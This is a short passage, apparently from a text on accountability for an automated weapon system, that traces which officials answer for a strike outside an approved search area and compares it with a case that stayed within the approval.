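The commander now has to explain why the brigade ignored a written limit. If the document never reached the brigade, the investigator can ask the Army who was supposed to send it. The programme manager has to explain why the launch software accepted a search area outside the approved map, since a simple check could have rejected it. The tester can show that the officials knew the coastal trials were unfinished, and the lawyer can show that the legal review covered only the desert. The operator has little to answer for unless the screen showed a warning.

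This version rightly reflects well on the approving officials, because they set a sensible limit and somebody else ignored it. An investigator might still ask whether they made sure the people launching the weapon would be told about the limit.

If the van had been in the desert instead, the commander would have stayed within the approval, and responsibility could be traced through the written reasons to the three officials. They had accepted the risk because they believed that no civilian agency used such a radar there. A committee could ask who told them that and when, and whether anyone had called the weather service.
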